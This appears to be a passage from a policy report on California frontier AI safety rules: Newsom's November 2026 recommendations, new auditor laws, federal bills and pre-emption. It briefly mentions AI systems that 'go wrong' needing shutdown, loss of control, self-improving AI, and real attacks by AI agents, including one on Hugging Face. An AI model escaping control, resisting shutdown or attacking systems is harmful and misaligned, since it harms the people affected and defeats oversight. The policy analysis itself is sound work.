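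The order also told agencies to speed up two new laws on auditors, which *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) summarises. SB 813 creates a category of state-approved auditors called independent verification organisations, which developers can choose to hire. If someone later sues a developer over harm from its model, the audit is relevant to the developer's liability but does not settle it. The state must set the criteria for approving these organisations by 1 May 2027. Starting in 2029, AB 1405 will require anyone who audits AI systems to join a public register and meet standards of independence and reporting.

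Neither law requires developers to be audited, but both prepare a supply of auditors in case the state later makes audits compulsory. This order is sensible, since the EU Code lets a company skip outside evaluation if it has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. But until audits are compulsory, a careless developer can ignore the new auditors.

The recommendations appeared on 18 November. The Government Operations Agency wrote the report with advice from the state's emergency office and four experts, including Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office, and Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University who works on regulation and AI alignment. The main proposals, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), would change who judges safety:

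| Subject | SB 53 | November 2026 recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Each developer sets its own | The state sets a baseline for every AI company |
| Outside testing | Voluntary | Compulsory during training, development and deployment |
| Shutdown | No requirement | Developers prepare verified shutdown plans, and the state can order a shutdown in an emergency |
| Self-improving AI | Covered only if a developer's framework covers it | The state can cap its development and use |

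According to *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Johnson, 2026), the shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, so it is narrower than the phrase "kill switch" suggests.

These recommendations have no legal force. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January 2027, has promised to work quickly with the legislature on standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown powers. He said that "California has the first frontier AI safety law in the country", but that it is not yet the strongest. The quotation comes from the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), which collected only favourable reactions and is therefore a poor guide to how much opposition a bill would meet. Moses notes that AI companies tend to oppose giving a government the power to shut down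 their models.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI praised the report but pointed out that it leaves the legislature to decide who chooses and pays the auditors, which could determine whether developers can seek out lenient ones. AVERI, a non-profit that promotes independent auditing, welcomed a proposal to treat any company that invests heavily in AI research as a large developer, whatever its revenue. That would close the gap in SB 53 that leaves out well-funded start-ups with few customers.

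AVERI also urged Newsom to call a special session because "frontier AI is not waiting on the legislative calendar". Its concern about timing is reasonable, since California laws normally take effect in the January after they pass. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would apply from January 2028, about eighteen months after the attack on Hugging Face. Moses lists faster routes, including an urgency clause, which needs two-thirds of the votes in the legislature.

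Who writes the new standards also matters. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Xavier Becerra's campaign promised a process that includes industry input but is "not captured by it". If the state simply adopted the industry's consensus practices as its baseline, every company would have to meet the same standard, but the leading developers would still have chosen most of its content.

### What would the federal bills do?

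Congress has not passed a comparable law, but members have made three major proposals. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how much the regulator could demand beforehand.

- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
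- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require the government's approval before a developer released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties in unintended ways. It would also let the government require limits on how quickly capabilities grow.

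The MONITOR Act departs furthest from SB 53's approach because developers would need an agency's approval to release each model. The agency could raise its expectations as it learned more, but it might be slow or too close to the companies it regulates. The SAFE AI Act would give the government similar insight into companies, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months. At the pace of 2026, developers could release several generations of models in that time.

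All three would leave stronger state laws in force. Anthropic's leaked draft bill, by contrast, would have displaced the main state safety laws.

### Would a federal law set a minimum or a maximum?

Congress can use pre-emption to make a federal rule either a floor or a ceiling. The federal minimum wage is a floor, so a state can require employers to pay more. A ceiling prevents states from requiring more than federal law does. Two bills could therefore impose identical duties on developers but differ on whether states can add stricter ones later, depending on one clause about state law.

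Suppose Congress adopted SB 53's duties for the whole country in 2027. If the federal law let states require more, Illinois could still require yearly audits from 2028, and California could still adopt its November recommendations. If it barred states from requiring more, both would probably be void. SB 53's gap in incident reporting would then apply nationally, and only Congress could close it. Congress has had so much difficulty agreeing that companies and states have acted first, so a disclosure law that California passed as a starting point could last for many years.

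Supporters of a single national rule have reasonable arguments. The same model serves users in every state, and complying with several sets of deadlines and definitions costs money without necessarily making anyone safer. A strict California rule also affects people elsewhere who cannot vote in California. A catastrophe would affect other states too, so a national standard is a natural goal.

But these arguments support a strong federal law more than a ceiling on state rules. If the federal standard is demanding, states have less reason to exceed it. If it is weak, a ceiling restricts the governments most likely to notice and correct the problem. California discovered that its definition of a reportable incident was too narrow only after applying the law for several months.

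The framework Anthropic proposed in June 2026 offers a compromise. It would require a federal regime at least as rigorous as the company's own proposals, and would limit pre-emption to specific functions such as testing for catastrophic risk. Courts would resolve any ambiguity in favour of the states, and people could still bring claims under state law. It would be difficult to decide whether a federal regime was strong enough, because Congress would be judging its own bill and a law that seemed rigorous in 2027 might look weak by 2029.

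Car emissions law offers another model. Federal law generally stops states from setting emission standards for new cars, but California can apply for a waiver to set stricter ones, and other states may copy them. This limits carmakers to two sets of rules while leaving one state free to experiment. But the waivers depend on federal goodwill, and in 2025 Congress voted to revoke several of them. Congress could instead give pre-emption an expiry date, so that it would have to reconsider the federal standard or return the subject to the states.

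Newsom has asked Congress and President Trump to adopt California's framework or treat it as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The administration has been moving in the opposite direction. Moses expects federal resistance to any binding safety requirement and notes that a Justice Department task force is already targeting California's AI laws. Lawsuits from the task force could weaken state laws without a new vote in Congress, though the government would have to persuade a court that existing federal law or the Constitution forbids those laws.

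### What has changed in two years, and what has stayed?

The two years since the veto of SB 1047 show that some parts of the rules are much easier to change than others.

| Subject | Autumn 2024 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| State safety standards in California | Newsom vetoed a duty of reasonable care | His administration recommends standards set by the state |
| Independent checks in California | Newsom vetoed compulsory audits | A voluntary scheme is law, and the state recommends compulsory testing |
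| Anthropic's promise to pause | Applied unless rivals were careless | Applies only in two situations |
| Main instrument | A safety document written by the developer | The same |
| Main dangers | Mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | The same, with more attention to self-improving AI |
| California's computing threshold | 10^26 operations in the vetoed bill | 10^26 operations in the law |

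Political positions changed fastest after new evidence emerged. In 2024, Newsom called for a better empirical basis before imposing strict rules. By September 2026, real attacks by AI agents had made that position harder to defend. The proposals are not yet law, and a new governor and legislature could still drop or weaken them.

Developers' safety frameworks have lasted through all of this. SB 1047 relied on them, as do SB 53, the New York and Illinois laws and the EU Code. In his September order, Newsom asked how outsiders could verify the frameworks, not what might replace them. The frameworks may have lasted because they are useful. Developers know their own systems, and a state standard still needs some record of how each company meets it. But companies, regulators and auditors have also organised their work around these documents, so replacing them would take more work now than in 2024.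 It is hard to tell how much each explanation matters, because nobody has tried a large alternative.

The list of dangers has been almost as stable. The main addition under discussion in California is AI that designs its own successors, which developers had already put in their frameworks. Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024, and OpenAI made self-improvement one of its three tracked risks in April 2025. The state now proposes to decide how far AI may go in designing its successors, which would transfer a large amount of power from the companies to the state. The proposals that the governor's office highlighted do not add discrimination or job losses to the catastrophic risks, and California continues to deal with such harms through separate laws.
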